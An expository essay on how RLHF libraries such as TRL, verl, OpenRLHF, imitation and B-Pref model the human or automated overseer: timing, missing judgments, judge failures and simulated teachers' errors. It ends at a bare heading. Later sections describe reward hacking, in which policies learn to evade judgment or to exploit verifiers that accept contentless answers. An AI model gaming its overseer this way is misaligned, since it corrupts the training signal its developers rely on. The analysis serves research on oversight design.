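# Assumptions about the Overseer in Alignment Research Software

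## Where the overseer enters a training run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgments of its behavior instead of a goal written as a formula. Developers use it when good behavior is easier to recognize than to define, as with a helpful answer to a question or a simulated robot's backflip, which was one of the early demonstrations. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. It is also a standard tool and object of study in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

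The *overseer* is whoever or whatever judges the behavior: a person, a group of people, another model or a short program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed a "human overseer" who could tell which of two pieces of behavior was better. Code has to represent that overseer as something definite, such as a function, a file or a network service. Researchers who build on an existing software library usually start from the form it provides, which affects what they can easily study. For instance, a library that can't represent a late answer is little help to someone studying slow overseers.

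### The loop

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. The rule by which it chooses actions is its *policy*. When the program is a language model, the model is the policy, and each action is a *completion*, one whole answer to a prompt. Normally a game or a simulator supplies the reward, but in RLHF the overseer supplies it. The policy produces some behavior, the overseer judges it, and the software converts the judgment into a number. A training algorithm then changes the policy so that behavior the overseer judged favorably becomes more likely, and the changed policy produces the next batch of behavior.

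People are too slow for this plain form of the loop, because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a person score all of it, so they trained a *reward model*, a second network that predicts the overseer's judgments, and used it to score everything. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair. Each experiment needed between thirty minutes and five hours of this work, and the judgments covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. RLHF of this kind therefore has two overseers, a person who judges a sample and a network that stands in for that person during training.

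*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe for language models into three stages. Developers train a model to follow requests, then collect human comparisons between completions and fit a reward model to them, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In the last stage the reward model supplies the judgments, which can lead to *over-optimization*, where the policy drifts toward text that scores well with the reward model while its true quality falls. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh human comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so the timing of the comparisons affects the result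 as well as the schedule.

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that checks an answer against a rule, a test or a known solution. Others prompt a language model, called an *LLM judge*, to grade or compare answers. Lambert describes RLHF today as one part of a longer training sequence, with verifiers supplying the reward in some of the other stages.

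### From a comparison to a number

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because, in some of their tasks, people found them easier to give than scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm still needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

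P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the overseer should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer the hidden scores from the overseer's choices, since the data record only those choices. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network's scores gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the overseer chose A and 1.31 if the overseer chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons until the scores predict the choices as well as they can. Chess ratings use the same idea, with games in place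 of judgments.

This picture of an overseer is rather flattering because it assumes that they judge on a single consistent scale and make mistakes on close calls but almost never on clear ones. Christiano and colleagues thought people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the human responds at random. Even with an enormous gap in scores, the human then has only a 95% chance of choosing the higher-scoring option. They counted an "equally good" verdict as half a preference for each side and excluded pairs that the human could not compare.

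### What PPO, DPO and GRPO do with a judgment

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for RLHF. It usually involves four models: the policy, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training (the reference), the reward model, and a critic. The reward model gives each finished completion a single score, which the critic tries to predict. PPO compares the outcome with the critic's prediction and makes the tokens (pieces of words) that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy, and a penalty for drifting from the reference restrains over-optimization.

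Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no critic. It trains on pairs of completions in which the overseer has already chosen one over the other, and each judgment contributes only which one won. DPO scores each completion by taking the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, then multiplying by a constant. It puts the difference between the two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training raises the probability of the chosen completion relative to the other.

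Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic but still uses scores. The policy writes several completions for one prompt, each receives a score, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Four completions with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the two that scored 1 with a weight of +1 and discourages the two that scored 0 with a weight of −1. If all four score the same, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores on that prompt. Developers can score completions with a reward model, though for mathematics and code they often use a verifier.

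The choice of algorithm helps determine what the overseer must judge and when. PPO and GRPO need scores for completions the policy has just generated. DPO needs a preferred completion from each pair, and in its basic form the pairs can be generated long before training.

### Five choices in the interface

Any code that connects a training algorithm to an overseer must specify who answers, when the answer arrives, what format it takes, what the overseer sees before answering, and what the program does if no answer comes. Some of these choices look like routine programming and get little discussion.

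Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the library TRL, describes a trainer for which the user supplies one or more *reward functions*, code that rates behavior with a number. A trained reward model can fill this role, as can any Python function that meets the requirements. A person can fill it only if somebody writes a function that contacts them. The function receives the prompts, the completions, any further columns in the dataset (such as a reference solution) and the current state of the training run. During the training step, it must return a list of decimal numbers, one per completion, with no place for a reason or a degree of doubt. The entry for a completion can instead be None if the function doesn't apply to it, as when a mathematics checker receives a programming task, and the trainer then ignores that function for that completion. None was not meant for cases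 where a human reviewer is unavailable.

In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, a contractor read one or two sentences about the task and watched two short clips. The contractor could then prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. Declining removed the pair from the data. The contractor did not see the rest of the run the clips came from.

### One pair of answers, three overseers

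Most libraries combine these choices in one of three ways: the *instant oracle*, the *batch labeler* and the *asynchronous service*. These names are descriptive, not standard terms in the field. We can compare the three using two completions of a prompt that asks why the sky is blue. The overseer prefers Answer A, which is two plain sentences, to Answer B, which fills a page with technical terms.

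With an instant oracle, the program passes the policy's new responses, A and B, to a function, waits for scores of perhaps 0.9 and 0.4, and updates the policy before it does anything else. The function may use a reward model, a verifier, an LLM judge or a *simulated teacher*, a program that produces preference comparisons from a known reward, sometimes with deliberate errors. TRL also accepts reward functions that call a remote service, and can run several at once, but the trainer still waits for the results, so even a slow remote service is treated as an instant oracle.

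The wait for rewards is short when a machine computes them. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full pass of PPO training on 1,024 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model took 471 seconds, of which computing rewards and token probabilities took 33. One person judging 1,024 items at the contractors' pace of three to five seconds each would need between 51 and 85 minutes, and longer if the items were pages about the scattering of light rather than the clips of a second or two that the contractors judged.

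With a batch labeler, a model, possibly not the one being trained, wrote completions A and B weeks before the run. An annotator chose A, and the prompt, the chosen completion and the rejected one became a row in a dataset. DPO can train on that row directly, or a reward model can learn from it. Either way, the annotator's work is finished before training starts. If the policy then begins to write a third kind of answer, short and confidently wrong, the dataset may contain nothing like it, and no one will be available to judge it until the developers pay for another round of labels.

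With an asynchronous service, the program puts A and B in a queue, ideally with a note of which version of the policy wrote them, and training continues with the judgments already collected. An annotator reaches the pair two hours later and picks A. By then the policy may no longer write anything like B. The gap between the version that produced the behavior and the version now in training is called *staleness*. Somebody has to decide whether to use a late answer as it stands, give it less weight, or discard it, and how long a pair can stay in the queue before the program removes it.

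A project can freely combine these designs. A standard RLHF run uses people as batch labelers and then the reward model as an instant oracle. Christiano and colleagues used all three designs in one project. Policy training, the collection of human comparisons and the fitting of the reward model ran asynchronously, and the comparisons accumulated in a database. For control experiments, a "synthetic oracle" gave immediate answers based on the true reward.

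Library documentation mostly uses "asynchronous" to mean that a library can generate text and train at the same time, which is how *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) defines the feature. Such a library can still require an immediate score for every completion.

### The libraries

Two libraries that recur in this subject come from research on simulated robots and other control tasks. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), from UC Berkeley, the research organization FAR AI and ETH Zurich, implements seven algorithms that learn from demonstrations or preferences, including the 2017 method. The team wanted dependable baselines, because small implementation details can make an old method look weak and a new one look like progress. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), also from Berkeley, is a benchmark for learning from preferences on walking and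 manipulation tasks. Testing algorithms on real people would have been too slow, so its overseers are simulated teachers that make several kinds of human-like error.

The other four serve language models. TRL, from the AI company Hugging Face, is a general-purpose library that now covers more than 75 training methods. OpenRLHF, whose team includes staff of ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba, spreads the four PPO models over separate processors so that developers can train models of more than 70 billion parameters. ByteDance's verl grew out of *HybridFlow*, in which Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat RLHF as a flow of data between computations and look for flexible, efficient ways to run it on many devices.

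NVIDIA's NeMo Gym supplies the tasks and scoring for such training. Its PyPI page, *NeMo Gym*, defines an environment as a dataset of tasks, a harness through which the model acts, a verifier and a record of the current state. The overseer here is the verifier, so it is part of the environment, and NVIDIA's documentation lists verifiers next to the tools the model can call.

The makers of the big language-model libraries describe their work mainly in terms of speed and scale. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with three rivals on fifteen features, and only one of these, whether a library could combine several reward models, concerned the source of the judgments.

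Hugging Face's March 31 release announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), compares monthly downloads from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public source of Python software. It also counts stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like. The release dates below come from Griggs and Moritz.

| Library | First release | PyPI downloads per month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
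| TRL | January 2023 | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| verl | November 2024 | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| OpenRLHF | July 2023 | 3,600 | 9,200 |

TRL has about 30 times as many downloads as verl and more than 800 times as many as OpenRLHF. It has fewer stars than verl and not quite twice as many as OpenRLHF. Downloads and stars cannot be tracking the same thing, and probably neither tracks research.

PyPI does not display download counts. Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate" because local caches lower them, mirror sites can push them either way, and some people run scripts to inflate them. The statistics service behind pepy's *The Python download index* warns that downloads measure events rather than people, and that automated builds and installations of dependent software add to the total. Dependent software probably adds a good deal to TRL's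 count, since the popular training tools Unsloth and Axolotl build on it. Automated cloud systems can also inflate the figures in ways that are hard to filter out. The talk *PyPI in the face* found only 10–15% of scikit-learn downloads marked as coming from automated tests, yet concluded that cloud workflows heavily influence download counts.

Even a perfect download count would not distinguish a company's nightly product build from a doctoral student's experiment on overseer error. Hugging Face acknowledges that most TRL deployments are private and that the library's full reach is hard to measure. The PyPI figures also omit researchers who copy B-Pref's code from GitHub and rewrite its simulated teacher, which is one of the most direct ways to use such software to study oversight.

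## The overseer as a function that answers at once

The instant oracle is the easiest overseer to program, because it needs only a function. That function contains assumptions about a person, though programmers may not think of it as a model of one. Most of these assumptions concern which values the function may return and what happens when it returns nothing usable.

### Ask, wait, store

In each round, imitation's training loop collects trajectories, which are records of what the policy observed and did. It cuts them into fragments, pairs the fragments and obtains a preference for each pair. It then trains the reward model on the stored preferences and the policy against the reward model. Two lines of the source code get and store the preferences. The first passes the whole list of pairs to an object called the preference gatherer and waits for it to return the preferences. The second adds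 the pairs and their preferences to the dataset.

The advantage of waiting is that the policy can't change while the overseer is deciding, so a slow answer is no more out of date than a fast one. The code also takes the newest trajectories first, because they come from the most relevant version of the policy. A slow overseer only makes the run longer, and perhaps not by much. The documentation's example, which trains a policy to swing up a pendulum, uses 200 comparisons. A person could finish them in 10 to 17 minutes at the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors needed in 2017.

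So the loop could work with a patient person at the keyboard, but a skipped question causes problems. The dataset requires exactly one number per pair, so 39 answers for 40 pairs would raise an error and stop the run. The gatherer can't return a shorter list of pairs to match, because it returns only the answers and the loop keeps the pairs. A programmer could delete the pair from the loop's own list, which Python passes without copying, but that would be a workaround. Using NaN ("not a number") for the missing answer would pass the check but do more harm. The loss function has no rule for missing answers, so one NaN turns the loss for its whole batch into NaN, and the next update ruins the reward model.

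There is also no value for "I can't tell". A human answer must be 0, 0.5 or 1, which is the probability that the first fragment is better, and 0.5 records indifference. If a programmer enters a refusal as 0.5, the reward model learns that the two fragments are equally good, which the person never said. The 2017 experiments avoided this by dropping such pairs.

imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the documentation page for this part of the library, describes synthetic preferences as "currently the only option" and adds that human ones could come later. The gatherer is an abstract class, a template that users can fill in for themselves, so nothing prevents a researcher from writing a human version. The work involved is considerable, though. Each fragment is by default 100 steps of observations and actions, together with the true reward for every step. The built-in gatherer simply adds up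 those rewards and derives a preference from the totals. For a person, somebody would have to turn the observations into video, show the clips, record the answers and keep the true rewards out of sight.

### How the other libraries ask

The language-model libraries use scores instead of comparisons. Their interfaces look similar but differ in how much the overseer function receives and what it can return.

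| Library | What the function receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| imitation | All pairs of fragments in a round, with true rewards | One number from 0 to 1 per pair |
| TRL | A batch of prompts and completions, other dataset columns, the state of training | A list with a number or None for each completion |
| verl | One answer, the name of its dataset, a reference solution, extra information | A number, or a dictionary that contains one |
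| OpenRLHF | A batch of full texts, prompts and reference answers | A dictionary of rewards, filtering scores and logs |
| NeMo Gym | One finished episode and the data for its task | A record that contains a reward |

TRL also gives the function two logging tools. Hugging Face shows how a function can use them to add columns to the table of completions, such as the answer it extracted from the text. An overseer could also log its reasons there for a researcher to read later, but the trainer updates the model using only the number the function returns.

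OpenRLHF separates two uses of a judgment. The "rewards" determine how strongly training pushes toward or away from a completion. When filtering is on, the library generates several answers to each prompt and uses their "scores" to help decide which prompts to train on. The example function in OpenRLHF's project description fills both entries with the same random zeros and ones, which meet every requirement of the interface. The function includes a comment instructing users to substitute their own logic.

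verl and OpenRLHF pass a reference answer as a standard argument. This suits mathematics, where the dataset usually supplies the solution. An overseer of open-ended advice would have to ignore the argument or use it for something else.

NeMo Gym moves the judging to a separate server. When an episode ends, the server's verify method receives the policy's output and returns the reward. NVIDIA's tutorial puts an LLM judge inside this method for a task that trains models not to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The judge reads the request and the response, writes an analysis, and ends with a label meaning "complied" or "refused", which the code converts to 1 or 0 respectively. The tutorial uses gpt-4o-mini as both policy and judge so that the reader doesn't need a second server. In production, the judge would typically have its own server.

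### What "async" overlaps

Several of these libraries accept "async" reward functions, which can start one slow request and work on others before the reply comes. Here "async" means that the waits for replies overlap, though the word suggests that the overseer can answer later.

In TRL, asynchronous reward functions overlap only with one another. In the April 2026 version of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the GRPO trainer runs any reward models and ordinary functions one at a time, then starts all the asynchronous functions together and waits for the slowest. If an ordinary check takes 10 seconds and three asynchronous judges take 20, 30 and 40, scoring takes 50 seconds, compared with 100 if they all ran one at a time.

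verl allows more overlap. Ding's *Reward Loop* describes a system that treats every answer as a separate task and spreads the tasks over many workers. It can score one answer while the policy is still generating others, if the reward comes from a rule or from a reward model with its own processors. By default, the reward model shares processors with the policy, so scoring waits until the policy has finished the whole batch. VeRL-Omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* applies the same idea to models that generate images and video, where a visual judge can take up a large part of each training step. The trainer still needs the scores before it can compute the update.

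OpenRLHF's asynchronous option overlaps generation with training, and a reward function written for it still returns its scores in the usual form.

An automatic judge can be slow. Companies that sell access to language models limit how many requests a customer can make per minute, and training produces requests in bursts. JoyboyBrian (2025), in *[algo] feat*, a code contribution that verl accepted in November 2025, added a reward manager that keeps requests within such limits. Its example settings allow 100 requests and 20,000 tokens per minute. At an estimated 2,000 tokens per request, the token limit permits only 10 requests a minute. Judging 1,024 completions at that rate would take about 102 minutes, longer than the 51 to 85 minutes one person would need at the 2017 contractors' pace. A customer with higher limits would finish much sooner.

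### When the judgment does not arrive

TRL's trainer sets no time limit on a reward function and does not catch its errors. If the overseer is a remote judge that never replies, training waits indefinitely. If the request to the judge fails, the error stops the run unless the user's reward function handles it. In the same source file, the trainer does catch errors from tools that the policy can call, such as a calculator. It gives the model the error message as the tool's result and adds the failure to its statistics, so training can continue.

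Users of verl can set a time limit for each call to a checking program, though the default is none. According to a comment in verl's source code, a checking program can get stuck on a long, degenerate answer, and one such call then blocks the entire training loop. When a call exceeds the limit, the reward manager abandons it, assigns a reward of 0, prints a message and continues. The limit depends on an alarm signal that works only in a program's main thread, so calls in other threads have no limit. The rate-limited manager also assigns a reward of 0 after a timeout and adds a note for debugging. Its example configuration allows 300 seconds.

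A judge may also reply with something the code can't read. Ding's page has two examples of reward functions that use a language model to score answers. One converts the last line of the reply to a whole number, so a reply that ends in anything else causes an error. The other catches the error and records a score of 0. Anyone who copies the second function is treating an unreadable reply as a sign of a bad answer, quite possibly without realizing it.

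TRL has offered separate judge classes for comparing completions. Hugging Face's *Judges*, in a version from October 2024, describes classes that return the position of the better completion, 0 or 1, or −1 if the judging process failed, for instance because the language model gave an invalid answer. The calling code is supposed to handle failures. If the programmer forgets this and uses the result directly as a list index to pick the winner, every failure would count as a vote for the second completion, because position −1 in Python means the last item in a list.

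NVIDIA has the most carefully worked-out rule for failed calls to a judge. Its reference page for the judge-handling code, *nemo_gym.judge*, describes a failed call as "a distinct outcome, not a wrong answer". If the connection drops, the login fails or the server returns an error, NeMo Gym writes the episode to a separate failures file and leaves it out of the averages. It keeps the policy's answer so that a judge can score it later where the setup supports this.

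An unreadable reply is different because the judge did respond. The reference page counts it as a legitimate wrong answer, while the tutorial treats it slightly more leniently, as a real score whose value the developer chooses in advance. In the refusal task that value is 0.5, halfway between complying and refusing. The developer of each benchmark decides how to treat an empty reply. Programming mistakes in the scoring code should cause ordinary errors, and NVIDIA warns developers not to record them as judge failures.

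The tutorial's example server breaks this rule by giving 0.5 to both failed calls and unreadable replies. NVIDIA tells developers of new servers to distinguish between the two. Even under the rule, the record of a failed call contains a reward of 0 and a tag marking the failure. The tag keeps the record out of the collected results and the metrics, but a training program that read the reward and overlooked the tag would penalize the policy for a network fault.

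### Four completions, one unanswered

TRL's None is meant to be more neutral than a zero. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the trainer ignores it. In the source code, the trainer converts None to NaN, then adds up each completion's rewards from all the functions, skipping any NaN. If there is only one reward function and it returns None, the total is therefore 0. The trainer logs a warning with the details of one affected completion and continues training.

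Suppose the policy writes four completions for a prompt. The overseer scores A and B as 1 and C as 0, and never gets to D. The trainer works with 1, 1, 0 and 0, whose mean is 0.5. TRL divides by the sample standard deviation, which averages the squared differences over three instead of four and comes to 0.577. (With the simpler formula, which gives 0.5, the weights would be +1 and −1.) The weight for D, usually called its advantage, is

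(0 − 0.5) / 0.577 ≈ −0.87

If the trainer instead dropped D and computed the mean and standard deviation from the other three, D would have no effect on the policy.

| Completion | Overseer's score | Advantage if silence counts as 0 | Advantage if the trainer drops D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.87 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | +0.87 | +0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.87 | −1.15 |
| D | none | −0.87 | 0 |

If the trainer scores silence as 0, training discourages D exactly as much as C, which the overseer actually rejected. It also reinforces A and B 50% more than it would if the trainer dropped D, and discourages C about a quarter less.

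A score of 0 is bad only on some scales. The documentation's sample functions for mathematics and code award 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the other three completions score 1, 1 and −1 and D gets no score, D's advantage is −0.26, which falls between those of a correct and a wrong answer. If a function gives only penalties, a completion with no score can even rank highest. When the others score −1, −1 and −2, D's advantage is +1.22, and training reinforces D the most.

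A second reward function doesn't necessarily help, because leaving the overseer's missing score out of the sum has the same effect as counting it as zero. If a format check gives all four completions 0.5, and the overseer gives A, B and C scores of 1, 1 and 0 but returns no score for D, the totals are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. D's advantage is again −0.87.

This treatment of None works well for its original purpose. In a dataset that mixes mathematics with programming, the mathematics checker returns None for every completion of a programming prompt. A guide to TRL's rewards, hosted by Mintlify, describes an accuracy function that returns None when it can't parse the reference solution, which all completions of a prompt share. If every completion in the group ends up with 0, every advantage is also 0, and the trainer does ignore the prompt. The treatment causes problems when only some completions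 in a group lack a judgment, which will often happen when judges are overloaded or people skip items.

An example in the documentation accidentally shows the harmless case. Its dataset mixes mathematics with programming, and the two programming prompts are labeled "code", but the function that should score them checks for "coding". Both reward functions therefore return None for those prompts. Anyone who ran the example as written would train on the mathematics alone, and the only sign would be a warning in the log.

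Another TRL setting, "normalize_then_sum", works better when only some reward functions return a score. It normalizes each function's scores before adding them and uses only the scores that exist. A completion without any score then gets an advantage of 0. Because the setting is one of two ways to combine several objectives, a researcher interested in absent overseers would not think to look there. The trainer can also mask the tokens of completions that were cut off for length, which excludes them from the update. A similar mask could exclude completions that nobody judged.

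Users can detect the problem by comparing two averages in the training logs. TRL calculates each function's average reward from only the answers it received, which gives 0.67 for A to D, but counts the missing answer as 0 in the overall average, which gives 0.50. With a single function at its normal weight, the two averages should match, so a gap between them means that judgments are missing.

Dropping unanswered completions has its own drawback, because a policy can learn to avoid being judged. In the example, C was wrong and received −1.15, while D received 0, so a policy that can't solve a problem would do better to write something the overseer can't process than to write a wrong answer. A 0 seems fair in the situation the verl comment describes, where the checker stalls because the answer is degenerate. But a long, correct proof could also exceed the time limit, and a 0 would then teach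 the policy to keep its proofs short.

How a failure is treated should depend on whether the answer caused it. NVIDIA's rule approximates this reasonably well, since a dropped connection is not evidence about the answer, whereas an unreadable verdict might be. The rule will sometimes be wrong, as when an enormous answer makes the judge time out. Sending the same answer to the judge again would help to separate the cases, because a temporary network fault should disappear on the second attempt, while an answer the judge can't handle will probably fail again.

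### When the overseer answers and is wrong

The software can check that a judgment is a number but not whether it is right. The 2024 page on TRL's judges includes a sample judge that is supposed to prefer the shorter of two completions, but its code returns the position of the longer one. Below the code, the page shows the intended output instead of the actual output. Training against this judge would make the model increasingly long-winded without producing an error message.

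LLM judges can go wrong in more ways. The code in NVIDIA's tutorial searches the judge's reply for the two labels and accepts whichever comes first, although the prompt asks for an analysis before the verdict. If the analysis mentions the "refused" label first and the verdict is "complied", the code records a refusal. NVIDIA also warns that judges can favor text because of its position. To reduce this bias, one of its servers can query the judge a second time with the reference answer and the policy's answer swapped. For exact matches and tests that a computer can run, NVIDIA recommends an ordinary verifier as faster, cheaper and more stable.

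Even random mistakes matter more on hard problems. A verifier might reject 20% of correct answers and accept 10% of wrong ones. On an easy prompt, where 50 of 100 completions are correct, it accepts 40 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so 11% of the rewards go to wrong answers. On a hard prompt, where only 5 of 100 are correct, it accepts 4 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones, so roughly 70% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

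Training can still improve the policy under these conditions. A correct answer has an 80% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 10% chance, so on average the updates favor correct answers. This holds as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, although the signal gets weaker and noisier as they rise. The improvement also depends on the verifier's mistakes being random. If the verifier reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce that kind. On the hard prompt above, an honest attempt earns an average reward of about 0.14, while a type of empty answer that the verifier accepts half the time earns 0.5.

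*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents this sort of failure in judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. The researchers found it when a training run collapsed and the policy's answers shrank to short phrases without reasoning, which the judge kept accepting. Other judges, including leading commercial models of the time, also accepted some answers with no content. Adding truncated answers, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data made it much more resistant. This addresses a known weakness, but a policy may learn to exploit others during training.

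A bad overseer can also go unnoticed because the policy improves anyway. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with different rewards and testing it on 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching deliberately incorrect answers by 24.1. The paper attributes much of this to training bringing out useful habits the model already had, and models from other families mostly failed to show the same gains. Someone who had left OpenRLHF's coin toss in place might therefore have seen this model improve substantially and concluded that the overseer worked.

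## How simulated overseers make mistakes

A simulated teacher has access to the true reward, so it could always answer correctly. Its designers decide how often it makes mistakes and what kind. Those choices are assumptions about how people make mistakes, and a default setting can change them without anyone noticing.

### A noisy teacher that is almost never wrong

The simulated teacher in imitation is a class called SyntheticGatherer. In the source code, imitation's *Learning reward models using preference comparisons*, it adds up the true rewards in each clip to get the clip's return, R. It then prefers clip A to clip B with probability

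P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)/T))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with returns as the hidden scores and a temperature, T, that controls how random the answers are. A random draw turns the probability into a 0 or a 1. At a temperature of zero, the class picks the clip with the higher return, or answers 0.5 if the returns are equal. A very high temperature makes every answer close to a coin toss. Users can also switch off the random draw and train the reward model on the probabilities themselves, which contain more information than a person's choice would.

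At the default temperature of 1, a clip that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, and a clip better by 4 wins 98% of the time. A clip better by 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons.

Whether 4 is a large difference depends on the task. Imitation's pendulum tutorial, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, uses clips of 100 steps. Episodes last 200 steps and have returns of about −1,200, so an average clip has a return of about −600. If one clip is average and the other is 1% better, their returns differ by 6, and the teacher picks the better clip 99.75% of the time. The teacher would err on 27% of comparisons only if the returns differed by 1, or one part in 600.

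The tutorial's log shows that its simulated overseer rarely makes mistakes. It records the average entropy of the answers in each round, which measures how unpredictable they are. This average was between 0.0002 and 0.03 in the six rounds, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. At these values, the overseer would be expected to make at most about one mistake in all 200 comparisons. An overseer who answered 10% of questions at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed people do, would make about ten.

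In November 2023, a user reported this as a bug under the title *SyntheticGatherer often gives nearly deterministic feedback* (timokau, 2023). The user pointed out that the formula is very sensitive to the scale of the rewards and that sums of rewards tend to be large, and suggested normalizing the returns or switching to something like B-Pref's teachers. The only reply was a thank-you and a promise of a code review.

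Raising the temperature would help with the pendulum, but the right value differs from task to task because temperature has the same units as return. At a temperature of 50, the teacher errs on 27% of comparisons between clips whose returns differ by 50. In a task where returns differ by at most 0.1, a teacher at the default temperature picks the better clip no more than 52% of the time. The default noisy teacher may therefore be nearly perfect in one researcher's experiment and nearly random in another's.

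SyntheticGatherer also has no setting for careless slips on easy questions. When training a reward model, users of imitation can allow for such slips by assuming that some fraction of the answers is random, as in the 2017 system, but the default fraction is zero. They have to write new code to simulate a teacher who makes these slips.

### B-Pref's teacher, line by line

Earlier researchers had often tested their algorithms on simulated teachers that made no mistakes at all. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and gave B-Pref a teacher with five adjustable weaknesses. For each pair of clips, it goes through four steps:

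1. **Skip.** If neither clip's return reaches a threshold, the teacher declines to answer, and the learner discards the pair.
2. **Tie.** If the two returns differ by less than a second threshold, the teacher calls the clips equally good.
3. **Choice.** Otherwise, the teacher draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry formula. A rationality constant, β, multiplies the difference in returns, so it is the inverse of imitation's temperature. A discount factor, γ, makes the teacher short-sighted.
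4. **Slip.** With probability ε, the teacher reverses its choice.

The short-sighted teacher here gives the most weight to the end of a clip, like a viewer who forgets the beginning. It multiplies each step's reward by γ once for every later step in the clip. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the final one. The imitation library also has a discount factor, but it gives more weight to the early steps, like a viewer who stops paying attention.

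The skip and tie rules ignore γ and count every step in full. If a researcher combined short-sightedness with ties, the simulated teacher would identify ties partly from steps that get little weight when it chooses a winner.

Because tasks have different reward scales, Lee and colleagues set the skip and tie thresholds to a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip. If the policy earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30 and both thresholds are 3. The thresholds rise as the policy improves. Lee and colleagues did not rescale β this way, so the teacher that relies on it has the same weakness as imitation's teacher.

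The published pseudocode also works properly only when rewards are mostly positive. Typical returns in the pendulum task are all far below zero, so a skip threshold of zero, read literally, would make even the perfect teacher skip comparisons between such clips. Anyone who copied B-Pref's rules into imitation, as the bug report suggested, would have to change them first.

The benchmark uses six versions of the teacher: one is perfect, and the other five have a single weakness each. The last column below shows how each would respond to clips with returns of 32 and 30 if the threshold were 3.

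| Teacher | Weakness | Response to returns of 32 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Picks the better clip |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Picks the better clip 88% of the time |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Picks the better clip 90% of the time |
| Skip | Declines if both clips are poor | Picks the better clip |
| Equal | Calls close pairs equal | Calls the clips equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Picks the clip that did better near the end, in most cases |

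(The paper's appendix gives ε = 0 for Mistake. This must be a misprint, because it would make Mistake identical to Oracle.)

Stoc and Mistake look similar on this pair but differ on easier ones. If the returns were 40 and 20, Stoc would almost never choose the worse clip, while Mistake would still choose it 10% of the time. Stoc's errors come mostly from close comparisons, while Mistake's are equally likely on any pair, as if a person occasionally pressed the wrong button.

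Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each combination. PrefPPO is the 2017 method with PPO as its training algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the policy explore without feedback, then rescores all of the policy's past experience whenever the reward model changes. They measured performance on the walking tasks by the policy's true return, as a fraction of the return from training directly on the true reward, and on the robot-arm tasks by the success rate.

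PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never label the worse of two behaviors as better, and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels, produced only marginal gains on a walking task with the Mistake teacher. It replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05, so that the reward model never becomes fully confident in any label.

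On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. One plausible reason is that Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, so its label does not show how close they were, as a tie would. Two of B-Pref's five "irrationalities" may therefore be sensible ways to answer, and an interface that forces a choice would rule them out.

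### What counts as the right answer

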